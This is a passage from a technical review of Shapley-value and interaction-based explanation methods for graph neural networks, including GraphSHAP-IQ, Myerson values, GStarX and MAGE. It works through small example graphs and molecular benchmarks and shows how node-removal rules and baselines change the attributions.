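A benzene ring consists of six carbon atoms, so we might expect a network trained to detect one to respond to all six together. For a 21-atom molecule with such a ring, Muschalik and colleagues found that the largest positive Möbius interaction was among exactly those six carbons. They found this without first defining the ring as a player, which Papillon and Miolane do in TopoSHAP.

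This network had three layers. In a two-layer network with a linear readout, the six-way interaction of an ordinary benzene ring must be zero, because two steps from any atom reach only five of the ring's six atoms. But the two-layer networks in the same study detected benzene almost as well, with accuracies of 85.1%, 88.6% and 90.5% for three types of GNN, compared with 85.7%, 90.4% and 90.8% with three layers. A six-way interaction is therefore not necessary for detecting most benzene rings. The finding of a six-way interaction describes how one network handled one molecule, and a network without that interaction would not necessarily be wrong.

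Pyridine has the same ring as benzene, with a nitrogen in place of one carbon. The network correctly classified it as not containing benzene, and the Shapley values picked out the nitrogen. In the order-2 Shapley-Taylor scores, however, the nitrogen's own term was zero, and its influence appeared in its pairs with the neighbouring carbons. Pairs among the five carbons counted against the prediction, most strongly those on opposite sides of the ring. Muschalik and colleagues suspect that the nitrogen's pair scores come from larger groups, as ab's score does in the a-b-c example.

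The baseline may also make the nitrogen stand out. If the features record the type of atom, the average over pyridine's ring is five-sixths carbon and one-sixth nitrogen. Replacing a carbon's features with this average changes them only slightly, while replacing the nitrogen's makes them close to a carbon's. The nitrogen would then get a higher Shapley value partly because its features change more.

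The 30-atom molecule that took 7,693 runs contains nitro groups (NO2), a known cause of mutations, and the network correctly classified it as mutagenic. In both the order-2 n-Shapley values and the Möbius interactions, the strongest scores belonged to interactions between the nitrogen and oxygen atoms, not to the nitrogen alone. This agreement matters because n-Shapley values can shift credit from single nodes to pairs, as in the a-b-c table, whereas Möbius interactions don't redistribute credit.

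In another example, Muschalik and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict how far chlorine would spread through a 32-node model of Hanoi's water system. Single-node terms, rather than interactions, accounted for most of the prediction, and over time the scores spread out from the reservoir in the direction of the flow. A map of ordinary Shapley values would lose little for a network like this.

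These individual examples match what chemists or engineers would expect. They show what interaction scores can reveal, but not how often the scores identify the right group across a dataset.

### When the readout is not linear

A nonlinear readout can create interactions between nodes at any distance. Take four nodes in a row, a-b-c-d, with features 1, 0, 0 and 1, a baseline of 0, and the same one-layer message passing as before. The pooled sum counts a's feature twice, at a and b, and d's feature twice, at c and d. Suppose the output layer subtracts 3 from the sum and replaces any negative result with 0. The output is then 1 if a and d are both present and 0 otherwise.

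Nodes a and d therefore have an interaction of 1, although they are three steps apart and no receptive field contains both. GraphSHAP-IQ would never run the network on a and d together. It would find zero for every group it considers, while the actual prediction is 1, so comparing the total with the prediction would reveal the problem. If the output layer kept negative results, the outputs would be -3 with neither node, -1 with only one and 1 with both. The interaction would then be 1 + 1 + 1 - 3 = 0, as the theorem requires.

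Muschalik and colleagues trained two-layer networks on the mutagenicity data, one with a linear readout and one with a small neural network as the readout. The two had similar accuracy. In the paper's example, the Möbius interactions differed substantially, and with the nonlinear readout some extended beyond the receptive fields. The order-2 scores were much more alike, and both highlighted the NO2 group. Someone who only wants to know which atoms and pairs mattered may get similar answers for both networks, but computing exact scores for the nonlinear one would require far more runs.

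They also warn that several other Shapley methods for graphs, including SubgraphX, implicitly assume that nodes outside each other's receptive fields barely interact. This assumption needs testing when the readout is nonlinear.

Linear readouts are common, and the networks that Muschalik and colleagues trained with them reached accuracies comparable to published benchmarks. The value function must also be the network's raw score for a class, because converting raw scores into probabilities is a nonlinear step. The removal rule also matters. If absent nodes were deleted, an averaging readout would divide by the number of nodes left, which depends on every node in the graph. Replacing the absent nodes' features with a baseline avoids this because the number of nodes stays the same.

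### How many terms a reader can use

A molecule of 30 atoms has 30 Shapley values, but an order-2 explanation of it can have 465 terms and an order-3 explanation 4,525. The theorem removes many of these when the readout is linear, but 7,692 groups in the mutagenic molecule could still have nonzero Möbius interactions. Muschalik and colleagues draw the scores on the molecule, with a link for each group. This makes a few strong interactions easy to see, but a drawing with thousands of terms is still unreadable.

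Bordt and von Luxburg note that researchers often consider a model interpretable if it is a sum of terms with at most one, two or three features each, and that terms with more features are harder for people to understand. For complex models, they draw one bar per feature and divide the score of each interaction equally among the bars of the features involved. The reader can then see how much of a feature's score comes from large groups, but not which features are in those groups.

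Stopping at order 2 keeps the list shorter but can hide the most important group. For example, if a network outputs 1 when all six carbons of a ring are present and 0 otherwise, the only Möbius interaction is a six-way term of 1. The order-2 Shapley-Taylor index divides this term equally among the 15 pairs of carbons, giving each pair 0.067. The n-Shapley values of order 2 are 0.2 for each pair and -0.333 for each carbon, so a reader might conclude that every carbon counts against a ring. Reporting only the six-way term would be shorter and more accurate.

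The right order therefore depends on the network, and a user can test for it. Bordt and von Luxburg show that if a model has no interactions among more than k features, its scores of order k describe it completely, and going to a higher order changes nothing. GraphSHAP-IQ computes scores of every order from the same Möbius interactions, so raising the order requires no more runs of the network. The user can start with the Shapley values and raise the order until the scores stop changing. If they keep changing, as they would for the ring, listing the few largest Möbius interactions makes more sense than showing every pair.

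## Counting only connected groups of nodes

In the a-b-c graph, the larger of the two interactions, 0.6 between a and c, comes from running the network on those two nodes with b deleted, which leaves no edge between them. The Shapley formula gives this coalition the same weight as ab and bc because its weights depend only on a coalition's size. On a sparse graph, most coalitions are disconnected. A path of 20 nodes has 1,048,575 non-empty coalitions, and only 210 of them are connected.

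Bui and colleagues argue that a network is never trained on such fragments, so its outputs on them may bias the scores. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that calls a film "quite good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". In the paper's graph of this sentence, no edge joins "not" and "good". The Shapley value still includes coalitions that contain "not" and "good" without "bad". These read like "not good" and lower the score of a word that helps make the review positive.

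### The Myerson value

In 1977 the game theorist Roger Myerson proposed a rule for players who can cooperate only if a chain of contacts links them. Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, call it probably the best-known solution of this kind. The rule replaces the value function v with

v*(S) = the sum of v(R) over the connected pieces R of S,

and then applies the ordinary Shapley formula to v*.

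In a-b-c, this lowers the value of ac from 0.6 to 0. Only the whole graph then has a nonzero value, so each node gets one third. The 0.6 is still part of the total, but it was previously an interaction between a and c, who got 0.3 each. It is now part of the interaction among all three nodes, who get 0.2 each, so b gains 0.2 and a and c lose 0.1 each.

Myerson showed that two axioms determine the rule. Component efficiency requires the scores of the nodes in each connected piece of the graph to sum to the value of that piece by itself. Fairness requires that deleting an edge change the scores of the two nodes it connects by the same amount.

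Like the Myerson value, the Shapley value satisfies fairness. If someone deletes the edge b-c and runs the network again, b's Shapley value falls from 0.133 to 0 and c's from 0.433 to 0.3, a drop of 0.133 for both. When absent nodes are deleted, removing an edge from any graph changes the Shapley values of its two ends equally, because it affects only the coalitions that contain both.

The Shapley and Myerson values differ on component efficiency. Removing the edge b-c splits the graph into two components, ab and c, and the network outputs 0.6 for the whole graph. The Shapley value gives a and c 0.3 each. The Myerson value gives every node 0 because the network outputs 0 for each component alone, so its scores no longer add up to the prediction.

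The Shapley and Myerson values agree when the model's output for separate pieces together equals the sum of its outputs for each piece. This happens if absent nodes are deleted, the readout is a sum, and the output layer only multiplies by weights. An averaging readout breaks this equality because it divides by the number of nodes present. A constant in the output layer also breaks it, because v* includes the constant once for every piece. Subtracting the output for an empty graph removes this problem, but probabilities still may not add correctly. If two separate groups of atoms each give a probability of 0.9, v* can assign the pair a value of 1.8.

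*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks with Myerson Values for Cheminformatics Approaches*, by Homberg, Modlich and colleagues, applies the Myerson value to GNN predictions for drug discovery. The documentation of Chemprop, a package for predicting molecular properties, includes a worked example that checks whether a network has learned to recognise a hydroxy group.

Exact computation needs only the network's outputs on connected groups, so the 20-node path takes 210 runs. The number of connected groups depends on the graph's shape. A graph with one hub linked to 19 neighbours also has 20 nodes, but every group that includes the hub is connected, so it takes 524,307 runs. For larger graphs, the Chemprop example recommends sampling.

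### C-Shapley, an earlier shortcut for text and images

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) had already used connectedness to reduce computation, with words or pixels as the players. L-Shapley scores a word by applying the Shapley formula only to the words within k steps of it. C-Shapley also drops the disconnected coalitions. To score "not" in "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", L-Shapley may run the model on "It not heartwarming". C-Shapley skips that coalition because "is" is missing, but it does use "not heartwarming". The number of runs per word grows exponentially with k for L-Shapley, but only in proportion to k² for C-Shapley.

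Chen and colleagues show that the average difference from the Shapley value is at most 4ε for L-Shapley and 6ε for C-Shapley, where ε is an upper limit on how much a word still depends statistically on more distant words once the nearby ones are known. The C-Shapley bound also requires this limit to hold for nearby words that don't touch the group. A distant word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so ε may not be small.

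They tested the methods on three text classifiers, allowing about four model runs per word. They masked the words each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence fell. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, and C-Shapley did best by a wide margin on questions and answers from Yahoo. C-Shapley also came first on two image datasets. With so few runs, the sampled Shapley estimates in the comparison were probably noisy. The results therefore support using connected groups when model runs are limited, but are weaker evidence on whether exact scores should ignore the other coalitions.

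C-Shapley is close to the Myerson value but not always equal to it. Both weight a connected group by how often, in a random order, the player comes after the rest of the group but before all of the group's outside neighbours. Chen and colleagues' formula for this weight assumes that the group has two outside neighbours, as a phrase in the middle of a sentence does. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula fails for groups at the ends of a line and on most other graphs.

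With corrected weights, C-Shapley gives a and c 0.333 each and b 0.133, for a total of 0.8. The Myerson value gives the missing 0.2 to b. When b joins a and c, C-Shapley subtracts the network's output on ac, 0.6, whereas the Myerson value subtracts the outputs for a and c separately, which are both 0. Chen and colleagues state that the two methods match when the effects of disconnected groups are additive.

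### GStarX and the sharing of surplus

Zhang and colleagues also reject the Myerson value because they find its fairness axiom unrealistic. If the edge between "quite" and "good" disappears, "quite" becomes an isolated, neutral word and should lose most of its score. "Good" is still positive and keeps its other edges, so it should lose less.

GStarX instead uses a value that Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro published in 2020. It starts from the surplus that a connected group S creates with a neighbour j:

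p(j, S) = v(S ∪ {j}) - v(S) - v({j}).

Each round adds a fixed fraction τ of these surpluses, one for each neighbour, to the value of S. The value of a disconnected group is the sum of the values of its connected pieces. The rounds repeat until the values stop changing, and a node's score is the final value of that node by itself. If τ is small enough, it affects how quickly the values settle but not the final scores.

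Take a-b-c with τ = 0.1. At the start, only the whole graph has any value, 1.

- In the first round, ab creates a surplus of 1 with c and keeps 0.1 of it. By symmetry, bc also rises to 0.1.
- In the second round, a receives a tenth of the 0.1 it creates with b, or 0.01, and so does c. Node b has two neighbours, so it receives 0.02. The pairs rise to 0.19.
- In the third round, a and c reach 0.026 and b reaches 0.052.

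Node b always gains twice as much as either of the other two nodes, and the three final values add up to 1. The table compares these values with those from the other two rules.

| Node | Shapley | Myerson | Hamiache-Navarro |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.25 |

Node b goes from the lowest score to the highest, although deleting it lowers the output only from 1 to 0.6, while deleting a or c lowers the output to 0. Its score of 0.5 comes from its position between the other two.

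Zhang and colleagues compare the sharing of surplus to message passing, since both move information between neighbours, but the resemblance is loose. A GNN passes messages for a fixed number of layers using learned weights, while the surplus keeps spreading until the values settle, in proportions that don't depend on those weights.

GStarX deletes absent nodes, and its value function is the predicted probability minus the average prediction over the dataset. For graphs with more than about ten nodes, it draws smaller subgraphs, computes the Hamiache-Navarro values within each and averages them. It never runs the network on a group larger than these subgraphs, so the average can differ from the value computed on the whole graph. For example, if GStarX drew only pairs from a-b-c, every score would be 0.

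### What GStarX finds in molecules and sentences

Zhang and colleagues tested GStarX on three sets of molecules, two sets of sentences and one set of planted motifs. They combined Fidelity+ and Fidelity- into one score between 0 and 1, where an explanation that changes nothing in either test gets 0.5. For each method, they report the best result from eight explanation sizes:

| Dataset | GStarX | SubgraphX | GraphSVX |
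|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 0.617 | 0.525 | 0.521 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.593 | 0.552 | 0.507 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 0.523 | 0.561 | 0.535 |
| GraphSST2 (sentences) | 0.552 | 0.549 | 0.505 |
| Twitter (sentences) | 0.572 | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.582 | 0.605 | 0.502 |

GStarX came first on four of the six datasets, but its largest lead was on MUTAG, whose test set has only 20 molecules. It took about 31 seconds per molecule on BBBP, compared with 76 for SubgraphX and 3 for GraphSVX.

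In the film review, GStarX gave "good" a normalised score of 0.115, compared with 0.037 from GraphSVX. This is consistent with the argument about "not good", but GraphSVX also handles absent words differently, so the disconnected coalitions may not explain the whole gap.

In one mutagenic molecule with nitro groups, GStarX selected the oxygen atoms but not the nitrogens that join them to the rest of the molecule. With only the selected atoms left, the network's confidence that the molecule was mutagenic rose by 0.234, compared with 0.143 when the complete nitro groups were kept. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the oxygens alone are enough for the network to predict mutagenicity.

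That conclusion relies on the network's output for disconnected oxygen atoms, and GStarX excludes such outputs from its scores. If these outputs are reliable enough to judge an explanation, it is hard to see why the scores should ignore them, and if they aren't, the conclusion is unreliable too.

### MAGE: pairs of nodes and several motifs

MAGE, from Bui and colleagues, combines connected groups with the interaction scores of the previous section. It replaces v with v* and computes the order-2 Shapley-Taylor index. The result is the Myerson-Taylor index. In a-b-c, v* has a single interaction, of size 1, among all three nodes. The Myerson-Taylor index divides it equally among the three pairs, so ab, bc and ac get one third each. Nodes a and c receive a pair score, though they share no edge, because b connects them in the full graph. The ordinary Shapley-Taylor index gives ac 0.733 and the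 other two pairs 0.133 each.

Bui and colleagues prove that five axioms determine the Myerson-Taylor index at any order k:

- Linearity works as it does for the Shapley value.
- The restricted null player axiom applies to a node that adds only its own value whenever it completes a connected group. The node receives that value and takes part in no interactions.
- Coalitional fairness covers two models that differ only in the value of one connected group. The difference must change the scores of all equally large sets inside that group by the same amount.
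- Interaction distribution prevents scores for sets smaller than k from absorbing the effects of larger groups.
- Component efficiency requires the scores inside each connected piece to add up to what that piece is worth, minus the value of the empty coalition.

The null player axiom is stated only in terms of connected groups, and the proof uses it to show that changing the output on a disconnected group cannot change any score. Two networks that differ only in their output on the disconnected group ac, 0.6 for one and 0 for the other, must therefore get the same explanation. The theorem identifies the right index if we assume that disconnected groups should be ignored, but it does not justify that assumption.

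After scoring the pairs, MAGE searches for several connected motifs that don't overlap. The user sets the maximum number of motifs and the total number of nodes. MAGE adds up the scores inside each candidate motif and uses an optimisation program to find the set of motifs with the largest total, ignoring signs. A setting controls how much negative scores count. MAGE can select two distant nitro groups without the atoms between them, which SubgraphX can't do because it returns one connected subgraph.

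MAGE can also show which parts of a graph count against a prediction. Bui and colleagues added a five-node cycle to a graph that their network classified as containing a grid. When MAGE weighted positive and negative scores equally, it highlighted both the grid and the cycle. The cycle had pushed the network towards its other class, "house". In a negative film review, MAGE separated the phrase "breaks neck" from the mildly positive "entertaining tricks".

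### MAGE's tests

Bui and colleagues compared MAGE with seven methods that alter the graph and track how the prediction changes, including GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GStarX. They also tested GradCAM, which uses the network's gradients. The ten datasets contain planted motifs, molecules, sentences and handwritten digits converted to graphs. Where the correct motifs were known, they gave every method the number of motifs and their total size in advance.

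Bui and colleagues write in their introduction that MAGE is up to 27.55% more accurate than the best competing method. That figure comes from AUC scores on mutagenicity data with a graph isomorphism network, a type of GNN, where MAGE scored 1.000 and the next best method, SubgraphX, 0.784. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the motif's edges from the rest. With a graph convolutional network on the same data, MAGE scored 0.993 and PGExplainer 0.949, a gain of about 5%. On benzene, GradCAM beat MAGE with both networks (0.964 to 0.959 and 0.928 to 0.784).

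To test connectedness more directly, Bui and colleagues ran MAGE with the ordinary Shapley-Taylor index in place of the Myerson-Taylor index. They also removed the requirement that each selected motif be connected. The scores measure the overlap between the selected nodes and the planted motif, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Pair scores | Motifs must be connected | BA-2Motifs | BA-HouseGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
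| Shapley-Taylor | no | 0.699 | 0.634 |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Myerson-Taylor | no | 0.854 | 0.819 |
| Myerson-Taylor | yes | 0.858 | 0.832 |

Forcing the final motifs to be connected made little difference. Ignoring disconnected coalitions clearly helped, but it helped less when the index also scored groups of three. On BA-2Motifs, the Shapley-Taylor index then reached 0.92 and the Myerson-Taylor index 0.96. The Shapley-Taylor index therefore found most of the motif even though it includes disconnected coalitions, but it needed 343,000 model runs per graph, compared with 25,000 for the Myerson-Taylor index.

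GStarX did badly in these tests. On BA-2Motifs with a graph convolutional network, its overlap score was 0.18, while choosing 5 of the 25 nodes at random would give about 0.2. On the mutagenicity data, its match with the known groups was no better than chance. Selecting only the oxygens of a nitro group would lower its accuracy there somewhat, but that can't explain the result on BA-2Motifs. Zhang and colleagues had ranked GStarX second on BA-2Motifs by fidelity, so the two tests give conflicting evidence about whether it works.

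### Whether the output on separate pieces is real

Myerson's rule is for players who can cooperate only when they have contact. In graph-level prediction, the readout puts every pair of nodes in contact, whether or not an edge joins them. Bui and colleagues note that the Myerson value equals the Shapley value on a complete graph, where every pair has an edge. The Shapley value is therefore appropriate if the readout counts as a connection, and the Myerson value if only edges count. *TN-SHAP-G* calls this choice a modelling decision that defines the game.

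Suppose a network outputs 1 for any graph with at least two nitrogen atoms and 0 otherwise, and the molecule is a chain of ten atoms with a nitrogen at each end and eight carbons between them. The Shapley values are 0.5 for each nitrogen and 0 for each carbon. Under the Myerson value, the nitrogens count together only when the whole chain is present, so each of the ten atoms gets 0.1. The carbons receive 0.8 in total, although adding a carbon to a coalition never changes the network's output.

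Real networks can behave somewhat like this. Muschalik and colleagues found interactions beyond the receptive fields in a network with a nonlinear readout. Zhang and colleagues' main tests used convolutional networks whose readouts took the maximum or the average over nodes, and neither operation adds up over separate pieces. Bui and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their index. It lets all nodes in a connected piece share information freely, while a GNN passes messages only as many steps as it has layers.

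The argument for scoring ac as 0 is that b's score shouldn't depend on the 0.6, which may be an accident of how the weights behave on an input unlike the training data.

We can test this by keeping the graph connected and replacing b with other nodes that are common in the training data. If a and c depend on b in particular, their joint effect should disappear when b changes. Suppose nodes with a feature of 0 are common in the a-b-c example. When one of these nodes replaces b, the network outputs 2.2. It outputs 0.6 if either a or c is also replaced this way, and 0 if both are. The joint effect of a and c is 2.2 - 0.6 - 0.6 + 0 = 1. They still reinforce each other through an ordinary connecting node, so the 0.6 appears to reflect something the network does on normal graphs, and setting it to 0 would hide that.

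A network's outputs on separate pieces deserve more trust if it has trained on graphs with unconnected parts and predicts new ones accurately. Chemical datasets may contain such graphs, for example when they record a salt as two unconnected ions. Another check is to train the network several times from different random starting weights. If the trained networks give similar outputs for whole molecules but very different outputs for ac, the 0.6 is probably an artefact.

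The motif tests of GStarX and MAGE cannot settle this, because a planted house or cycle is always connected, which favours a rule that credits only connected groups. Bui and colleagues ran a more informative test on two image classifiers, treating 49 patches of a picture as the players and neighbouring patches as connected. They measured how far the sum of the scores for a group of patches differed from the network's change in output when only that group was present. With one score per patch, the Shapley and Myerson values had nearly equal errors (0.083 for both on one network, 0.058 and 0.057 on the other). With scores for pairs of patches, the Myerson version did better, most clearly on the second network (0.032 against 0.062). Neither classifier was a GNN, so the question about the readout remains open.

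On a small graph, the runs for the Shapley value already cover every connected group, so a user can compute both values from them. If both rank the same atoms highest, the choice between them matters little for that ranking. If they differ, as they do for b, replacing the connecting atoms takes only a few more runs.

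## What it means to remove a node or an edge

How we remove b determines whether a and c stay connected. Deleting b leaves two separate nodes, while changing only b's features keeps the path between a and c. The removal rule also sets the value of every other coalition, so it can change the scores as much as the choice of players does.

### One graph under five rules

The table shows five rules applied to the one-layer a-b-c network with the sum readout. The players are the nodes, which have features of 1, -0.5 and 1.

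| Rule for absent nodes | Still pass messages | Still in the readout | Output with all absent | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | no | no | 0 | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.433 |
| Isolate, keep features | no | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Set features to 0 | yes | yes | 0 | 0.8 | -0.6 | 0.8 |
| Set features to the graph's average, 0.5 | yes | yes | 1.8 | 0.7 | -2.2 | 0.7 |
| Set features to -0.54 | yes | yes | 0 | 0.483 | 0.033 | 0.483 |

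Node b has the highest score under isolation and the lowest under the other four rules. In the last row, the coalition ac has a value of 0.9, compared with 0.6 under deletion, and all smaller coalitions still have a value of 0. That one change lowers b's score from 0.133 to 0.033.

With the average as the baseline, the scores add up to -0.8, although the prediction is 1. The network outputs 1.8 when all three nodes have average features, and the scores divide up only the difference between the prediction and that output. A reader who sees the scores without the 1.8 could easily conclude that the network predicted a negative number.

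Duval and Malliaros considered replacing an absent node's features with random or expected values, but chose to isolate the node because this "totally removes" its effect. That is true when the network predicts something about another node. In a graph-level prediction, an isolated node that keeps its features still adds them to the readout, as in the second row, where nodes a and c get credit only for the messages they exchange with b.

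Some methods use masks with values between 0 and 1, such as GNNExplainer's edge weights. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues warn that any value other than 0 or 1 may introduce new meaning or noise into the graph. Shapley values don't need such masks, because a player is either present or absent. Some of the algorithms, including *TN-SHAP-G*, do use fractions, but as the probability that a player is present. Averaging the outputs under these probabilities can give a different result from using the fractions as inputs. Suppose a network outputs x + y - 1, or 0 if that is negative, where x and y are 1 for present players and 0 for absent ones. If each player is independently present with a probability of one half, the average output is 0.25, whereas setting both inputs to 0.5 gives an output of 0.

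### Effects on the rest of the graph

Removing a node, like deleting an edge, can change the weights of the messages that remain. Suppose a node averages messages of 1, 1 and 4 from three neighbours, giving 2. Deleting the third neighbour lowers the average to 1, because the weight of each remaining neighbour rises from a third to a half. Setting the third neighbour's message to 0 instead lowers the average to 0.67. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025), which selects edges without using Shapley values, scales each message by its mask and adjusts the average to the number of neighbours that still count. In this example, that gives the same result as deletion.

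The rules also differ in whether messages can still pass through an absent node. In the two-layer network that predicts a value for node a alone, b and c each scored 0.5 under isolation, because c can't affect a without b. If absent nodes instead have their features set to 0, b scores -1 and c scores 1, because c's message passes through b even when b is absent. GraphSVX's restored paths are meant to have a similar effect.

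Deletion can turn a molecule into a structure that can't exist. Deleting the oxygen from ethanol leaves ethane if the software recalculates the hydrogens, but deleting one carbon from a benzene ring leaves an impossible molecule, a chain of five carbons that the stored features still describe as aromatic.

Adding edges causes other problems. GraphSHAP's toggling rule, which adds a motif's missing edges, could give a carbon atom a fifth bond, though this isn't a concern in the brain networks GraphSHAP was designed for. Perotti and colleagues compared toggling with simple removal on random graphs of 100 nodes. They had added six motifs to some graphs and removed them from others, with different probabilities, so they knew roughly what each motif's score should be. Toggling matched the expected scores better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But the expected scores also included credit for motifs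 they had taken out, which simple removal can hardly detect because few or no edges are left to remove.

### Choosing a baseline

Replacing a node's features requires choosing replacement values, called the baseline. A node whose features are close to the baseline gets a score near zero, because replacing them changes little. This is why b scores only 0.033 in the last row of the table. If the baseline were -0.5, the same as b's feature, b would score 0.

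The average baseline fails on graphs whose nodes all have the same features, as in some of the planted-motif tests. The average equals each node's own features, so replacing them changes nothing and every node scores zero, however strongly the network relies on the motif. Deletion still works normally on these graphs.

A baseline can also add information. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) shows that blacking out three regions of an image can create a black line that itself affects the network's output. The paper argues that a wrong baseline makes fragments of one joint effect look like several separate patterns. Something similar happens in a-b-c, where the game has only two nonzero Möbius interactions under deletion but five with a baseline of 0, including -0.6 for a and b together. A baseline of -0.54 also gives two, so counting interactions would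 favour it over 0, even though it is so close to b's own feature that it hides most of b's effect.

*TN-SHAP-G* tests three baselines on mutagenicity data, each with 30 molecules of up to 20 atoms. The network's output across coalitions had a standard deviation of 0.20 with the average baseline, 0.24 with all zeros and 6.45 with all ones. The features in this dataset record an atom's type, so a baseline of all ones describes an impossible atom that is every element at once.

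The paper concludes that Shapley values for single atoms are robust to the choice of baseline, because the cosine similarity between the method's estimates and the exact values was at least 0.976 with all three baselines. But each comparison used the same baseline for both, so it shows that the approximation works with each baseline, not that the baselines give similar scores. Exact computation would have a similarity of 1 under all five rules in the a-b-c table, even though b's score ranges from -2.2 to 0.4.

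A second test compared deletion with the average baseline on 15 molecules of up to 14 atoms. Under deletion, the estimates were slightly less accurate for single atoms (0.989 against 0.9999) and clearly less so for pairs (0.886 against 0.991), even though the approximating model for deletion had higher capacity. The paper's explanation is that deleting nodes changes the routes that messages take, which makes the values less smooth. In a test on synthetic graphs with continuous features, the estimates explained 86% of the variation in the exact scores under deletion and 98% under feature replacement. Deletion therefore seems to produce games that are harder to approximate.

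These tests required the exact scores under both rules for the same graphs. Comparing the two sets of scores would have shown how much the rule matters on real molecules, but the paper does not report that comparison. The closest evidence so far is from Papillon and Miolane's greedy method, which isn't a Shapley method. It matched the benzene motif much less closely when they zeroed atoms' features instead of removing the atoms.

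### Inputs unlike the training data

The main argument against deletion, as against disconnected coalitions, is that the network was never trained on graphs like the ones it produces. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (2020) made this argument early on, using a network that detects cliques (groups of nodes that are all joined to one another), where removing one edge can split the graph in two. The paper proposes that explanations should use only graphs consistent with the training data. Taken literally, that would exclude most of the coalitions a Shapley value requires on a sparse graph.

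*GInX-Eval* (2023) describes a way to detect the problem, using the MUTAG molecules. Removing only uninformative edges should not change the network's accuracy, so any drop suggests that the thinned graphs are unfamiliar to it. Accuracy fell less for a network fine-tuned on thinned graphs than for the original, and stayed fairly high even when the graphs had lost a large portion of their edges. The remaining edges still contained enough information to predict the label, so some of the original network's errors must have come from unfamiliar inputs.

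This is why several methods leave the graph's structure unchanged. Yuan and colleagues set the features of absent nodes to zero in SubgraphX because graphs are "very sensitive to structural changes". Muschalik and colleagues considered running the network on only the nodes that are present, but argued that GNNs are fitted to particular structures, such as molecules, and do badly on isolated subgraphs. They chose a fixed baseline partly because its theory is well understood, but acknowledged that deleting nodes or edges could reveal other properties of the network.

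Keeping the graph's structure avoids disconnected pieces, but the inputs are still unlike anything in the training data. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so on average about half the players are absent. For a molecule of 30 atoms, this means that about 15 atoms typically have blank or average features.

Blank atoms also reveal where the original atoms were. Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, measured this leak with a network that predicts solubility. They collected pairs of molecules that share a substructure, chose the pairs whose predicted solubilities differed most, and masked everything outside the shared part. If the mask hid the rest of each molecule completely, the two predictions would be equal.

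Setting the features to zero reduced the average difference only from 2.81 to 2.08 when the masked part had one attachment point, and from 2.52 to 1.60 when it had several. One likely reason is that the network averages over all atoms, including the blank ones. If the shared part has ten atoms, the network divides the sum by 15 in a molecule with five other atoms and by 40 in one with 30 others. The blank atoms also receive messages and pass them on.

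Deletion would pass this test as long as the software recalculated the atoms' features, because both molecules would become the same graph. Passing would not show that the network's output on the shared part is reliable, since the output could be the same for both molecules and still be wrong.

The right choice depends partly on what the user wants to know. Replacing an atom's features measures the effect of having that kind of atom at that position, while deleting the atom also includes the effect of having any atom there. Replacement is therefore closer to what a chemist has in mind when considering swapping a nitrogen for a carbon, and deletion is closer to removing a side chain. If a network recognises planted motifs by their shape alone, only changes to the structure can show which nodes matter.

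### Atom masking in a study of condensates

These choices affect current research. Khambhawala, Rekhi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning molecular determinants of selective small-molecule partitioning across biomolecular condensates*, used SHAP to study how drugs collect in condensates, dense droplets of proteins, nucleic acids and other molecules in cells. Their GNN predicts, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly a molecule concentrates in each of four condensates.

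One method masks an atom by setting its features to zero. It also multiplies each bond's features by the masks of its two atoms, so a bond keeps its features only if both atoms are unmasked. All the connections stay in place. The baseline is the molecule with every atom masked, and the method estimates Shapley values by restoring the atoms in random orders.

Khambhawala and colleagues examined two molecules, each with similar predictions for all four condensates. For one, the predictions ranged only from -0.74 to -0.64. The most important atoms still differed between condensates, and the researchers conclude that the model has learned different chemical rules for each condensate. Across the whole dataset, carbon and nitrogen atoms had both positive and negative scores, and halogen scores tended to rise from fluorine to chlorine and bromine.

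The masking rule makes condensates harder to compare. For each condensate, the atom scores add up to the model's prediction minus its output for the fully masked molecule, and that output can differ between condensates. Suppose the model predicts -0.7 for two condensates, but its output for the masked molecule is -0.7 for one and 1.3 for the other. The atom scores then add up to 0 for the first and -2 for the second, although the predictions are identical. This could explain some of the differences between the maps. Khambhawala and colleagues also scale the scores by the contributions of all the atoms in the molecule. If they divide by the signed total, a total near zero would make every score look large.

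The masked molecule also keeps its atom count, rings and branches. Any effect these alone have on the model's output is therefore part of the baseline and is not attributed to any atom. Reporting the four baseline outputs for each molecule would make the maps much easier to compare.

### Retraining the network

One remedy is to include altered graphs in training. Kubo and colleagues did this for networks that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, where nodes are entities and each edge represents a relation between two of them. They trained a second network on the same data with edges removed at random. On the full graphs of four datasets, it was about as accurate as the original network. As they removed more edges, its accuracy fell less than the original's.

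The way edges are removed in training also matters. Kubo and colleagues trained another version in which edges far from the entity in question were more likely to be removed, since useful explanations tend to be local. They then tested both versions on neighbourhoods of increasing size. On one dataset, the version trained with uniform removal got worse at a range of three to five steps, although the larger neighbourhoods contained more information, while the version trained with distance-based removal kept improving. For Shapley values, the equivalent would be to make the removals in training match the coalitions in the formula, by first choosing how many players to remove, with every number equally likely, and then choosing which ones.

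If the coalition values come from a second network, the scores add up to that network's prediction and describe how it works. The two networks may rely on different edges even if they are equally accurate. The same objection applies to fine-tuning on altered graphs, and to the "student" network that *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes as an earlier remedy. Training the original network with random removal before anyone uses it avoids this problem, but doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

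### Filling the gap with something realistic

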